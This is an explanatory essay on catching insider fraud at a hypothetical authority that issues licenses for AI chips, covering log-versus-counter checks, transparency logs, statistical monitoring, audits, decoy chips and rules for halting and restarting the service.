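Exact comparisons are the best checks to start with because honest activity rarely fails them. The simplest compares the service's log with a counter inside the hardware security module, which goes up by one with every signature and which nobody can turn back. If the counter rose by 147,212 yesterday but the log has only 147,209 new entries, the module signed three licenses that nobody recorded.

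The service should write each log entry before it asks for the signature, so that a license missing from the log always needs explaining. If the service crashes between the two steps, it leaves an entry for a license that was never signed, which does no harm.

Every log entry should also match a request and an active entry in the chip register, and every register entry should match a statement that two people signed.

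| Records to compare | What a mismatch suggests | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Module's counter and log | A license that bypassed the log | Signatures made with a stolen copy of the key |
| Log and requests | A license that no owner asked for | A false request |
| Log and register | A license for an ineligible chip | A false enrollment |
| Register and signed approvals | An entry that someone edited alone | An approval by two people whom a buyer deceived |
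| Licenses issued and licenses used | Stockpiling, or licenses that went to another chip | A smuggled chip enrolled as an honest one |

A thief who signs licenses on his own computer doesn't advance the module's counter, but the authority may detect him from the chips' attestations. If a chip of the 2024 type attests that it has used license number 61 when the authority has issued it only 57, someone else is signing licenses. This check would catch a thief who sold extra licenses to registered owners, but not one who supplied only smugglers, because they would never send the authority an attestation.

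### A day has only 24 hours

A chip running at 1.7 GHz completes at most 1.47 × 10^14 clock cycles a day, so in 30 days it can use up at most 4.4 licenses of 10^15 cycles each. If the issuance policy lets a chip have one license in use and one in reserve, it can receive at most six new ones over that period, even if it started with none. If the log shows nine, more than two licenses' worth of work is unaccounted for.

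The owner may have stockpiled the extra licenses. With chips of the 2025 type, someone may instead have submitted nonces from a smuggled chip under the registered chip's ID. Two chips working full time under one ID use 48 hours of allowance a day. The check is weaker if the registered chip is mostly idle, because a smuggled chip can then use the allowance for the idle hours. Signed meter readings would fix this by letting the authority compare the licenses with the work the chip did instead of the most it could have done.

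Restarts give an insider an excuse for extra licenses, because a chip that has lost its allowance in a power cut legitimately needs a second license in the same week. Petrie also suggests that a chip with several usage meters could discard the rest of its license if their readings disagreed, which would create another legitimate need for an early replacement.

Suppose 1% of a million chips restart during each 6.8-day license, which leads to 10,000 legitimate replacement licenses. An insider could submit nonces from 10,000 smuggled chips under registered IDs and record each one as a restart. The recorded restart rate would then double to 2%, which might look like the result of unreliable power.

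But the timing of the false restarts could expose him. A real power cut can come at any point in a license, so on average the chip loses half its allowance. If the insider records a false restart halfway through a registered chip's license, the real chip still requests its next license on schedule, 3.4 days later. The records show that it received 6.8 days' worth at the false restart, so the real request looks like a second restart. He can avoid this by recording the false restart just before or after a real renewal, but then the records would show thousands of chips losing power within hours of renewing.

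Power cuts affect whole racks or buildings, and a data center has its own records of them. But single chips also restart by themselves, so a lone restart proves little. A better check would be to have the chip count its restarts in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and sign the count.

### A log that nobody can rewrite

These comparisons are worthless if the insider can edit the log. Certificate authorities have a similar problem, and the public logs that help expose false web certificates come from a system called Certificate Transparency. Engineers at Google designed it after an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google's sites in 2011. It works roughly like this:

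1. A certificate authority sends each certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed promise to publish it, typically within 24 hours.
2. The website presents these promises along with its certificate. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject public certificates that don't have enough of them.
3. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and publishes a newly signed root.
4. Anyone can ask for a short proof that a certificate is in the tree, or that yesterday's tree forms the first part of today's. The second proof fails if the operator has changed or removed an old entry.
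5. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their names that they never requested.

A log does not keep out false certificates, but it makes them public. An operator might keep two versions of the log and show auditors the one without the false certificates, so the people who monitor the log also need to compare the root hashes they have received.

If AI chips refused every license that came without proof of logging, someone who stole the issuing key would have to publish each license in the log or steal the log's key as well. If they published 10,000 licenses in a day, the log would contain 10,000 more than the module had signed.

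Such a log could also let a government prove to a suspicious rival that it has not licensed a certain chip. If the chip rejects unlogged licenses, the lack of a license for it in the log is proof, as long as the rival trusts the chip to make that check.

As with delegation certificates, chips would need new firmware or circuits to check for logging. A public list of device IDs would also tell competitors how many chips each company runs. The log could instead contain a fingerprint of each ID combined with a secret number that only the owner and the auditors know.

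Licensing a smuggled chip has no obvious victim, so the authority would have to pay people to read the log. But honest owners would have a reason to read their own entries. If an insider had used their IDs for false restarts, they would see licenses they hadn't requested.

### When most alarms are false

A smuggled chip with a false enrollment passes every exact check. The authority could look for subtler signs, such as a request from an unfamiliar network address, but honest owners sometimes change networks too.

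If a million chips renew their licenses daily, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests produces about 1,000 false alerts a day. The table uses a generous assumption that the same test catches 80% of illicit renewals.

| Illicit renewals a day | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
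| 10,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |

When the thing you are looking for is rare, even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms. This is called the base-rate problem. In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied it to detecting computer break-ins. In his example, 20 of a million log records a day came from break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 would have to wrongly flag no more than one honest record in 100,000.

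At half an hour per alert, 1,000 alerts would take 63 people a full day. They would also get used to dismissing them.

Testing each owner's totals is more practical than testing each renewal. If the authority tests 1,000 owners a day instead of a million renewals, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives one false alert a day instead of 1,000. Totals can also reveal a pattern when each request is only weak evidence. Suppose 5% of honest requests come from an unfamiliar address, but 10% of one owner's do. Over 1,000 requests, the authority would expect about 50 from unfamiliar addresses, give or take 7, but it would find 100.

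The authority should make the same comparison for employees and sites. A corrupt employee may work for several owners, and a smuggler may use several employees.

### The visa officer who rarely refused

Michael Sestak oversaw visas for temporary visits at the US consulate in Ho Chi Minh City. In 2013 he pleaded guilty to taking more than $3 million in bribes to approve visas for nearly 500 people, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Consulate Official Pleads Guilty To Receiving More Than $3 Million*. He knew before the interviews which applicants had agreed to pay, and he often ignored whether their applications were true.

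Sestak refused a far smaller share of visa applications than his consulate did overall, according to an investigator's affidavit cited in West Hawaii Today's *Foreign Service officer made millions in visa-for-money scam, feds charge* (2013). Between May 1 and September 6, 2012, the consulate received 31,386 applications for temporary visas and refused 35.1% of them. Sestak handled 5,489 and refused 8.2%. In August, shortly before he left, he refused 3.8%.

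If the consulate's total includes Sestak's own cases, as it appears to, the other officers refused about 41%. At that rate, he would have refused about 2,240 applicants instead of 450. With as many cases as he handled, chance alone would change the refusal rate by less than one percentage point.

The bribes explain at most 500 of those roughly 1,800 missing refusals. Sestak may have been lenient with everyone to keep the paying applicants from standing out, or he may have seen easier cases. His refusal rate was a good reason to investigate him, but it couldn't show which visas he had sold. If he had treated everyone else as his colleagues did, 500 bribed approvals would still have lowered his rate to about 32%. Whether that would look suspicious depends on how much honest officers' rates differ.

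The investigation started with an informant, who told the consulate in July 2012 that 50 to 70 people from one village had paid for visas, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Foreign Service officer pleads guilty in visa fraud-bribery scandal* (2013). Sestak admitted that he had been approving such applications since February. Investigators then traced the online applications by their internet addresses. The Justice Department's *U.S. Foreign Service Officer Charged With Conspiracy To Defraud The United States* (2013) reports that charging documents linked fraudulent visas to an address that one alleged recruiter controlled.

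A licensing authority could look for the same kind of link, such as ten supposedly unrelated companies sending requests from one address. It could also list chips that one employee rejected and another later restored, because many of Sestak's customers had been refused visas before.

### Adding up small differences

An insider can avoid standing out by adding only a few bad licenses a day. A cumulative-sum test detects such a small, steady excess. Factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

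Suppose each help-desk employee issues an average of 16 replacement licenses a day to chips whose restarts the service could not confirm. The daily number varies by about 4. To detect an extra 4 a day, the test subtracts 18, which is halfway between 16 and 20, from each day's number and adds the result to a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's licenses − 18)

The total can't fall below zero, so an employee can't build up credit with a run of quiet days. If it exceeds 20, the test raises an alarm. Here are nine invented days for an employee who has started adding about four bad licenses a day:

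| Day | Licenses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 4 |
| 2 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 6 | 23 | 15 |
| 7 | 20 | 17 |
| 8 | 19 | 18 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 (alarm) |

No single day looks unusual. If the daily numbers follow a Poisson distribution, as random arrivals would, the test takes ten or eleven days on average to catch this employee. An honest employee would set it off roughly once every two years, so an office of 20 would have a false alarm about every five weeks. A simpler rule that flagged any day with more than 28 licenses would take about 29 days to catch him and would give more false alarms.

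An insider who added only one license a day would go undetected for about four months on average. But if each license lasts a week, that would keep only about seven smuggled chips running. Keeping 10,000 running would take about 1,470 added licenses a day, which would set off the alarm on the first day.

The test depends on knowing what is normal. If the insider was already cheating when the authority measured the average, the average of 16 already includes his bad licenses. If software recalculates the average from recent weeks, he can raise it slowly. Legitimate demand for replacements also jumps after a storm, so it is better to compare employees who handle similar requests in the same week than to compare each only with his own past.

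### Random audits

An auditor can also pick licenses at random and investigate them thoroughly. If a share *q* of licenses are illicit and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose 1,000 of a million daily renewals are illicit and the auditor checks 0.1% of all renewals, or 1,000 a day. The auditor has a 63% chance of finding at least one illicit renewal in a day and a 99.9% chance in a week.

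Those figures assume that the auditor recognizes every bad license he sees. If he recognizes only one in ten, the chance of detection falls to about 10% in a day and 50% in a week, and it takes a month to reach 95%. If he only compares the license with a false register entry, he will never find anything. He needs outside evidence, such as a photograph of the chip in its rack with that day's code beside it, or a call to the site's landlord.

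At half an hour each, 1,000 audits a day would take 63 people. But a smuggled chip renews its license repeatedly, so the authority can check more slowly. About 13 people could do 1,000 audits a week, which would give them a 63% chance of finding a bad license each week and a 95% chance within three weeks.

The auditor should draw the sample from the log after the licenses are in it, using a random number that nobody in the service could have predicted. Otherwise an insider could keep his licenses out of the sample.

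### Decoy chips

The auditors could also keep some chips that should never receive a license and request licenses for them. They might mark some as stolen and others as scrapped, and leave the rest out of the register. Since there is no legitimate reason to license any of these chips, a license for one would mean that a check had failed or someone had bypassed it.

Decoys can expose a hidden exception in the rules. Suppose an insider has made the service skip the register check for device IDs that end in a particular pair of digits, which covers 1% of chips. One randomly chosen decoy has a 1% chance of exposing him, and 300 have a 95% chance. At an assumed $20,000 each, 300 working chips would cost $6 million, but defective chips could be used instead if they could still produce a valid request.

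Decoys do little to expose an insider who adds only his customer's chips to the register, because he has no reason to touch anyone else's. To catch him, investigators would need an undercover buyer who owned some blocked chips and offered to pay to have them restored.

Only the auditors should know which chips are decoys. They should keep these chips in their own custody so that no one can use a license issued by mistake.

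### Tips and time off

Tips uncover more insider fraud than audits, management reviews or automated monitoring. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that the professional body's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these cases, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions found no more than 5%.

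The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. These figures probably understate how long frauds last, because they leave out frauds that nobody has found.

Twelve months would be a long time for chip licensing, because an insider could add about 20,000 chips in that time by using the 55 spare enrollments a day that 10% headroom leaves.

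Frauds that companies found through account reconciliation, automated monitoring or surveillance had typically lasted six to eight months. At 55 chips a day, six months comes to about 10,000 chips. Frauds at organizations that used surprise audits or proactive data monitoring also caused roughly half the losses and lasted roughly half as long as frauds at organizations that didn't. These checks may have caused the difference, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to use them. Automated checks may also catch the clumsier frauds, which would have ended early anyway.

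About 55% of the tips came from employees and 21% from customers. Organizations with a formal way to report fraud detected it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. A licensing authority should therefore take reports from both its own staff and outsiders, including technicians who install chips and shippers who see someone relabel a crate. A reward might help, since a working smuggled chip is worth far more than most informants earn in a month.

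ACFE also lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs linked to the highest losses, with a median loss of $250,000. The authority could require every employee to take two weeks off each year without access to the system. If an insider had to push through each weekly license himself, his customers' licenses would run out while he was away. Auditors could look for chips whose licenses stopped being renewed during his vacation and started again when he got back. This check wouldn't expose a false register entry, which would keep working while he was away.

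### What Nvidia could contribute

Most of an authority's records come from its own staff or from chip owners. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, could provide a third source. It began as an optional service for monitoring data centers, but Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use it so that the US Commerce Department can check which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

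A small program on the customer's server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says it can verify a chip's integrity cryptographically through its attestation service. Before the program's release, TRT World reported that Nvidia would estimate a chip's location from the travel time of messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster.

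A licensing authority could compare this information with its register. If the register placed 5,000 chips in Malaysia and Nvidia's data placed only 4,000 of them there, the authority would know where to send an inspector. Fleet Intelligence also records power use, according to Converge Digest, so it could help expose false restarts by showing that a chip was running when an insider claimed it had lost power. If the insider had borrowed an honest owner's IDs, that owner would have no reason to falsify the readings.

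Its coverage is limited, though. A hundred thousand chips would be a tenth of the assumed fleet, and probably a smaller share of the real one. Converge Digest adds that the tool can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, but that attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For an H100, the authority would have to trust data from a server the owner controls.

A smuggler won't install the program, so the authority would learn most from chips that failed to report. That works only where reporting is compulsory, and Nvidia hasn't explained how it will enforce the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia disclosed no penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company did not give a start date or the exact method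 for verifying locations in audits.

Fleet Intelligence can only observe. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia stressed this about the original version. This is an advantage for catching an insider at the licensing authority, because the data come from people who can't issue a license.

### Who the monitors work for

Because Sestak ran the visa section, a report on officers' refusal rates that went only to the head of the section would have gone to him. A licensing authority would have the same problem if its monitors reported to the manager of the issuing service, because a corrupt manager could explain away an alarm or change the alarm threshold.

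ACFE's figures suggest this is a common weakness. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. When whistleblowers told someone in the organization instead of using a formal channel, they most often went to their direct supervisor (32%), which doesn't help if the supervisor is taking the bribes.

Nvidia's own arrangements have drawn similar concerns. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), its new heads of compliance, security and national security will all report to Jensen Huang, the chief executive at the center of the foreign-intelligence inquiry. CBS News reports that the compliance chief will also answer to the board. Nvidia's data would still be independent of a licensing authority's staff, but they would be much weaker evidence about Nvidia's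 own sales.

The monitors should therefore work for a different employer than the people who run the service, with a budget those people can't cut. In the United States they could work for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, so a president who controlled the licensing authority would not also control the monitors. They should receive the counter readings and log entries directly from the module, since the service's managers could leave things out of a weekly summary.

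Monitors need to read everything but should not be able to change the register or issue a license. A smuggler could still gain by bribing a monitor who knew all the decoys and the alarm thresholds, since that person could explain how to avoid both. The authority should therefore divide the decoy list among several people and keep the thresholds from anyone who holds part of it.

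## What should happen when a check raises an alarm?

Suppose the monitors find that the hardware security module has signed three licenses that nobody recorded. The cause might be a software fault, or an insider testing a way around the log before using it for thousands of chips. If the authority stops issuing licenses while it investigates, honest data centers will go idle as their current licenses run out, but if it continues, an insider could keep signing unrecorded licenses.

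### The price of a halt

Rental prices give a rough value for the work an idle chip would have done. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price on November 28 at $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $10.85 for the much newer B300. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cited an index from the startup Liquid Compute that had the B300 at $7.19 in late November. At these prices, a million idle H100s would cost their owners about $71 million a day, and a million idle B300s between $173 million and $260 million. An assumed price of $2 an hour gives $48 million a day, which looks low.

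These figures are still rough, because an owner who can do the work next week loses less than the rent, while a hospital that needs an answer today may lose much more. The calculations below use $7.19.

By the same measure, 10,000 smuggled chips do about $1.7 million worth of computing a day, a hundredth of the daily cost of a full halt once every chip has stopped. So a full halt is worthwhile only if the harm from illicit computing is at least 100 times its rental price. The harm could be that large, since the governments that would want licensing are worried about what the chips could be used to build. But if the authority knows which chips are illicit, it can refuse licenses to those chips alone.

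### How long investigators have

Suppose each chip has a 14-day license and renews it halfway through, which brings its allowance back up to 14 days. If the authority stops issuing licenses today, every chip that runs continuously has between 7 and 14 days left. Investigators have a week before the first honest chip stops, but a smuggled chip that got its license just before the halt can also run for the full 14 days.

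The table gives the same calculation for other lengths. It counts only chips already in use, and assumes that there are a million of them, that renewals are evenly spread, that there are no power cuts, and that everyone gets new licenses as soon as the halt ends.

| License length, renewed halfway | First honest chip stops after | Last illicit chip stops after | Cost of a seven-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|
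| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | $1.08 billion |
| 6.8 days | 3.4 days | 6.8 days | $328 million |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | Nothing |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | Nothing |

More frequent top-ups would also provide more time, without a longer license. If chips topped up their allowance every day instead of every seven days, all of them would have at least 13 days left when a halt began, and an illicit chip could still run for no more than 14 days. This would require seven times as many signatures, and chips of the 2024 type would soon run out of fuses.

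A week may be too short anyway. Microsoft took at least two weeks to suspend the first test accounts after its fraud team noticed the spike in Xbox subscriptions.

Power cuts shorten the time further. If a chip restarted during a halt, Petrie's 2024 type could fall back on a spare license, but the 2025 type would stop at once. If 1% of a million chips restart every 6.8 days, a seven-day halt would idle about 10,300 of them for an average of three and a half days each and cost $6.2 million. A single power cut on the first day at a site with 100,000 chips would cost about $121 million by the end of the week.

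The authority could avoid most of that by replacing only the allowance a chip lost. If a chip had nine days left when the halt began and restarts two days later, the service would license it for seven. An insider could still report false restarts, but each one would gain him only the time left on a registered chip's license. This works only while the authority trusts the module enough to let it sign anything.

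### Stopping less than everything

The authority has milder options than a full halt. The losses given here assume 14-day licenses renewed after 7 days, 550 new chips a day, and no restarts.

| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | Misuse that can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one request | Nothing for seven days, then $173 a day | Everything else the insider is doing |
| Freeze one owner with 2,000 chips | Nothing for seven days, then up to $345,000 a day | Misuse through other owners |
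| Freeze enrollment and exceptions | $2.3 million in the first week, from new chips that wait | Renewals for chips with false entries |
| Halt everything | $2.3 million in the first week, from new chips that wait, then up to about $173 million a day | Up to 14 days on licenses already issued |

Freezing enrollment and exceptions is probably the best first response to an unexplained alarm. The freeze stops new chips, unblocking, exceptional licenses, policy changes and rate-cap increases, which include most of the ways an insider can gain a lasting benefit. The million chips already in the register continue to renew their licenses.

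The freeze doesn't address false entries made before the alarm. If investigators believe the false enrollments began within the past 30 days, they can also hold renewals for every chip enrolled in that period. Under a cap of 605 enrollments a day, that is at most 18,150 chips, less than 2% of the fleet. But if the fraud could go back 520 days, as long as the fraud at AT&T ran before the company first detected it, they would have to hold renewals for as many as 314,600 chips.

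When a suspect owner's chips reach their last day of allowance, the authority can license them one day at a time until it knows more, instead of granting either 14 more days or none.

The three unrecorded licenses require a different response, because a freeze on enrollment would not stop the module from signing a fourth. If the service has several modules, staff could move renewals to those whose counters match the log and shut off the one whose counter does not. If none of the counters match, a full halt is hard to avoid.

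### Let's Encrypt in 2020

No licensing authority has had to make this choice, but Let's Encrypt has faced a similar one. Before it issues a certificate for a website, it looks up which certificate authorities the website's owner allows. Industry rules require that lookup to be no more than eight hours old. In 2020, a fault in its software meant that when an order contained several domain names with outdated lookups, the software checked one name several times and never checked the others.

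jsha (2020), in *Let's Encrypt*, an incident report to the browser maker Mozilla, dates the fault's first effect to August 23, 2019. On February 18, 2020, a user pointed out an odd error message, and another user suggested that the software might be skipping checks. Staff looked at the logs, concluded that only the message was wrong, and gave the repair normal priority. Eleven days later an engineer working on it found the real fault. He or she confirmed it at 03:08 UTC, the operations team turned off issuance at 03:10, and a corrected version was running by 05:22. It took Let's Encrypt two minutes to stop and eleven days to realize that it had a reason to.

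The certificates Let's Encrypt had already issued were a harder problem. The fault affected 3,048,289 valid certificates, about 2.6% of the total, and the rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all by March 5. It revoked 1,711,396 (56%) in time. Owners had already replaced nearly all of these. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), it gave top priority to 445 certificates for websites whose records now forbade it to issue them, and it deliberately left the other 44% unrevoked.

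That left 1,336,893 certificates, about 65% of them in use. *Let's Encrypt*, a second report to Mozilla by jaas, argues that revoking them would have harmed the web, because people who saw the resulting errors would look up how to turn off their browser's revocation check and never turn it back on. Mozilla had declined to grant an exemption and told Let's Encrypt to weigh the harm itself. Let's Encrypt kept revoking certificates as owners replaced them, and none were left by May 29, twelve weeks after the deadline.

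This is good evidence that operators hesitate to break a large working fleet, even when a written rule requires it by a set date. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an attack. Let's Encrypt believed the fault had probably caused no significant misissuance, and leaving the certificates alone may well have been the right decision.

In chip licensing, a long pause in issuing would also have the same effect as revocation. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for two hours without breaking any website, and only revoking existing certificates would have done so. But if a chip authority stopped issuing expiring licenses, legitimate chips would start to shut down a week later. The authority would probably stop as quickly as Let's Encrypt did, then come under heavy pressure on the sixth day to start again, whether or not it had found the cause. An insider would only have to keep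 the investigators confused until then. So the authority should decide in advance which chips it will keep licensing if the cause is still unknown on day six.

### Who may stop the service

One person should be able to freeze enrollment and exceptions at any hour. A false alarm that lasts a day would cost buyers about $47,000 in delayed chips, while waiting for a colleague to wake up could give an insider time to finish what he is doing.

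One person should also be able to hold an owner's renewals, since the seven-day margin protects most of the chips if the hold is mistaken or malicious. Somebody from another organization would have to confirm the hold by the fifth day. If nobody did, the owner would get one-day licenses until somebody decided, so that neither a competitor who gave a false tip nor someone helping a smuggler could benefit from delaying the decision.

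A full halt is different because an employee who could order one alone could use that power for extortion or on behalf of a foreign government. Under the general test of reach and reversibility, a halt needs approval from two people with different employers.

Requiring an outside approver could make the response too slow, since Let's Encrypt's two minutes would not have been enough to find one. One person could therefore be allowed to pause the service for an hour while looking for a second approver. In an ordinary hour, about 60 chips would restart and about 23 new ones would arrive, and the wait would cost their owners around $300 in total. In the hour after a power cut at a site with 100,000 chips, a pause could cost $719,000. A malicious employee could wait for such a moment, or pause the service again every hour, so nobody should be able to pause it a second time until someone has reviewed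 the first pause.

Software can also halt a service by accident. After the 2020 fault, Let's Encrypt built an automatic comparison of its logs to catch skipped checks. According to jsha, the comparison needed logs from two data centers. When staff took one center down for maintenance, a message queue filled up, log processing stopped, and the system automatically stopped issuing certificates. Staff restored service by switching off the log forwarding, and later replaced it with a process that sends logs in batches and can't hold up issuance.

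An insider could deliberately overload a check until his colleagues switched it off to keep a million chips running. Disabling a check should therefore require two people, as a restart does. The service must write each log entry before it asks for a signature, but it can compare the entries with other records later, using a copy of the log.

### Overrides, lost networks and lost keys

At some point the normal approvals will be impossible to get. For example, both approvers might be on the same delayed flight while a hospital's computing provider waits for licenses. Many organizations keep an emergency override account for such cases, a login that skips some of the usual approvals. An exemption of this kind let Kvashuk order gift cards at Microsoft.

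The module should therefore limit what the account can do. It could allow only one-day licenses for chips already active in the register, at one named site. The account would have no access to enrollment, unblocking, rate caps or the list of approvers. Two people would each hold half of the password, which would stop working after 24 hours, and the monitors would get a message as soon as anyone used the account. To make sure the later review takes place, the account could stay locked after each use until the monitors had finished reviewing that use.

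Many emergencies won't need an override. If the connection between the chips and the authority fails for longer than the licenses last, Petrie suggests sending nonces and licenses by satellite or carrying them on storage devices. Even a large site's nonces would probably fit on a cheap memory stick. He estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and if that is the figure for one chip, 100,000 chips would need a gigabyte. If the chips lost power before the courier returned with the licenses, though, they would generate new nonces and the licenses would be useless. An insider might also fake a network failure to use a channel with fewer checks, so requests on a memory stick should face the same policy and caps as any others.

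Losing the issuing key is worse, because no chip that trusts it could renew its license again. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, with strong physical security at each.

If the alarm is about a *stolen* key, destroying those copies would be the worst response with chips of the 2025 type, because the thief's copy would still work and only he could license the chips. A full halt would do similar harm more slowly, by stopping honest chips while the thief kept signing licenses. After a theft, the authority should keep renewing honest chips. With the 2024 design, it could also move them to a new key through a firmware update.

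### Starting again

Two people with different employers should have to approve any restart after a halt, and neither should be someone whose earlier approvals are under investigation. They need some evidence that the fault is gone. Before 2020, Let's Encrypt had an automated test for repeated lookups, but it requested a certificate with only one name, so it could never have triggered the fault. As part of the repair, engineers changed the test and confirmed that it failed on the old software. A licensing authority could require a similar test, using a request that the old software wrongly grants and the repaired software refuses.

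A backlog of licenses could keep chips idle after the decision to restart. If a halt lasted the full 14 days, every chip would need a new license at once. A million chips with 1,000 security blocks each would need a billion signatures. Signing modules running at twice their usual rate would take three and a half days to produce them. The average chip would wait an extra 1.75 days, adding about $302 million to the cost of the halt. To be able to halt its fleet, an authority therefore has to pay for signing capacity that it will almost never use.

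The usual rate cap would also block the surge, so the two approvers would have to raise it. The increase should cover only the chips that were in the register when the halt began, and should expire after a few days. Otherwise an insider could cause an alarm to get the higher cap. The first licenses should vary in length between 7 and 14 days, so that chips that restart in the same half-week don't all need renewal at the same time.
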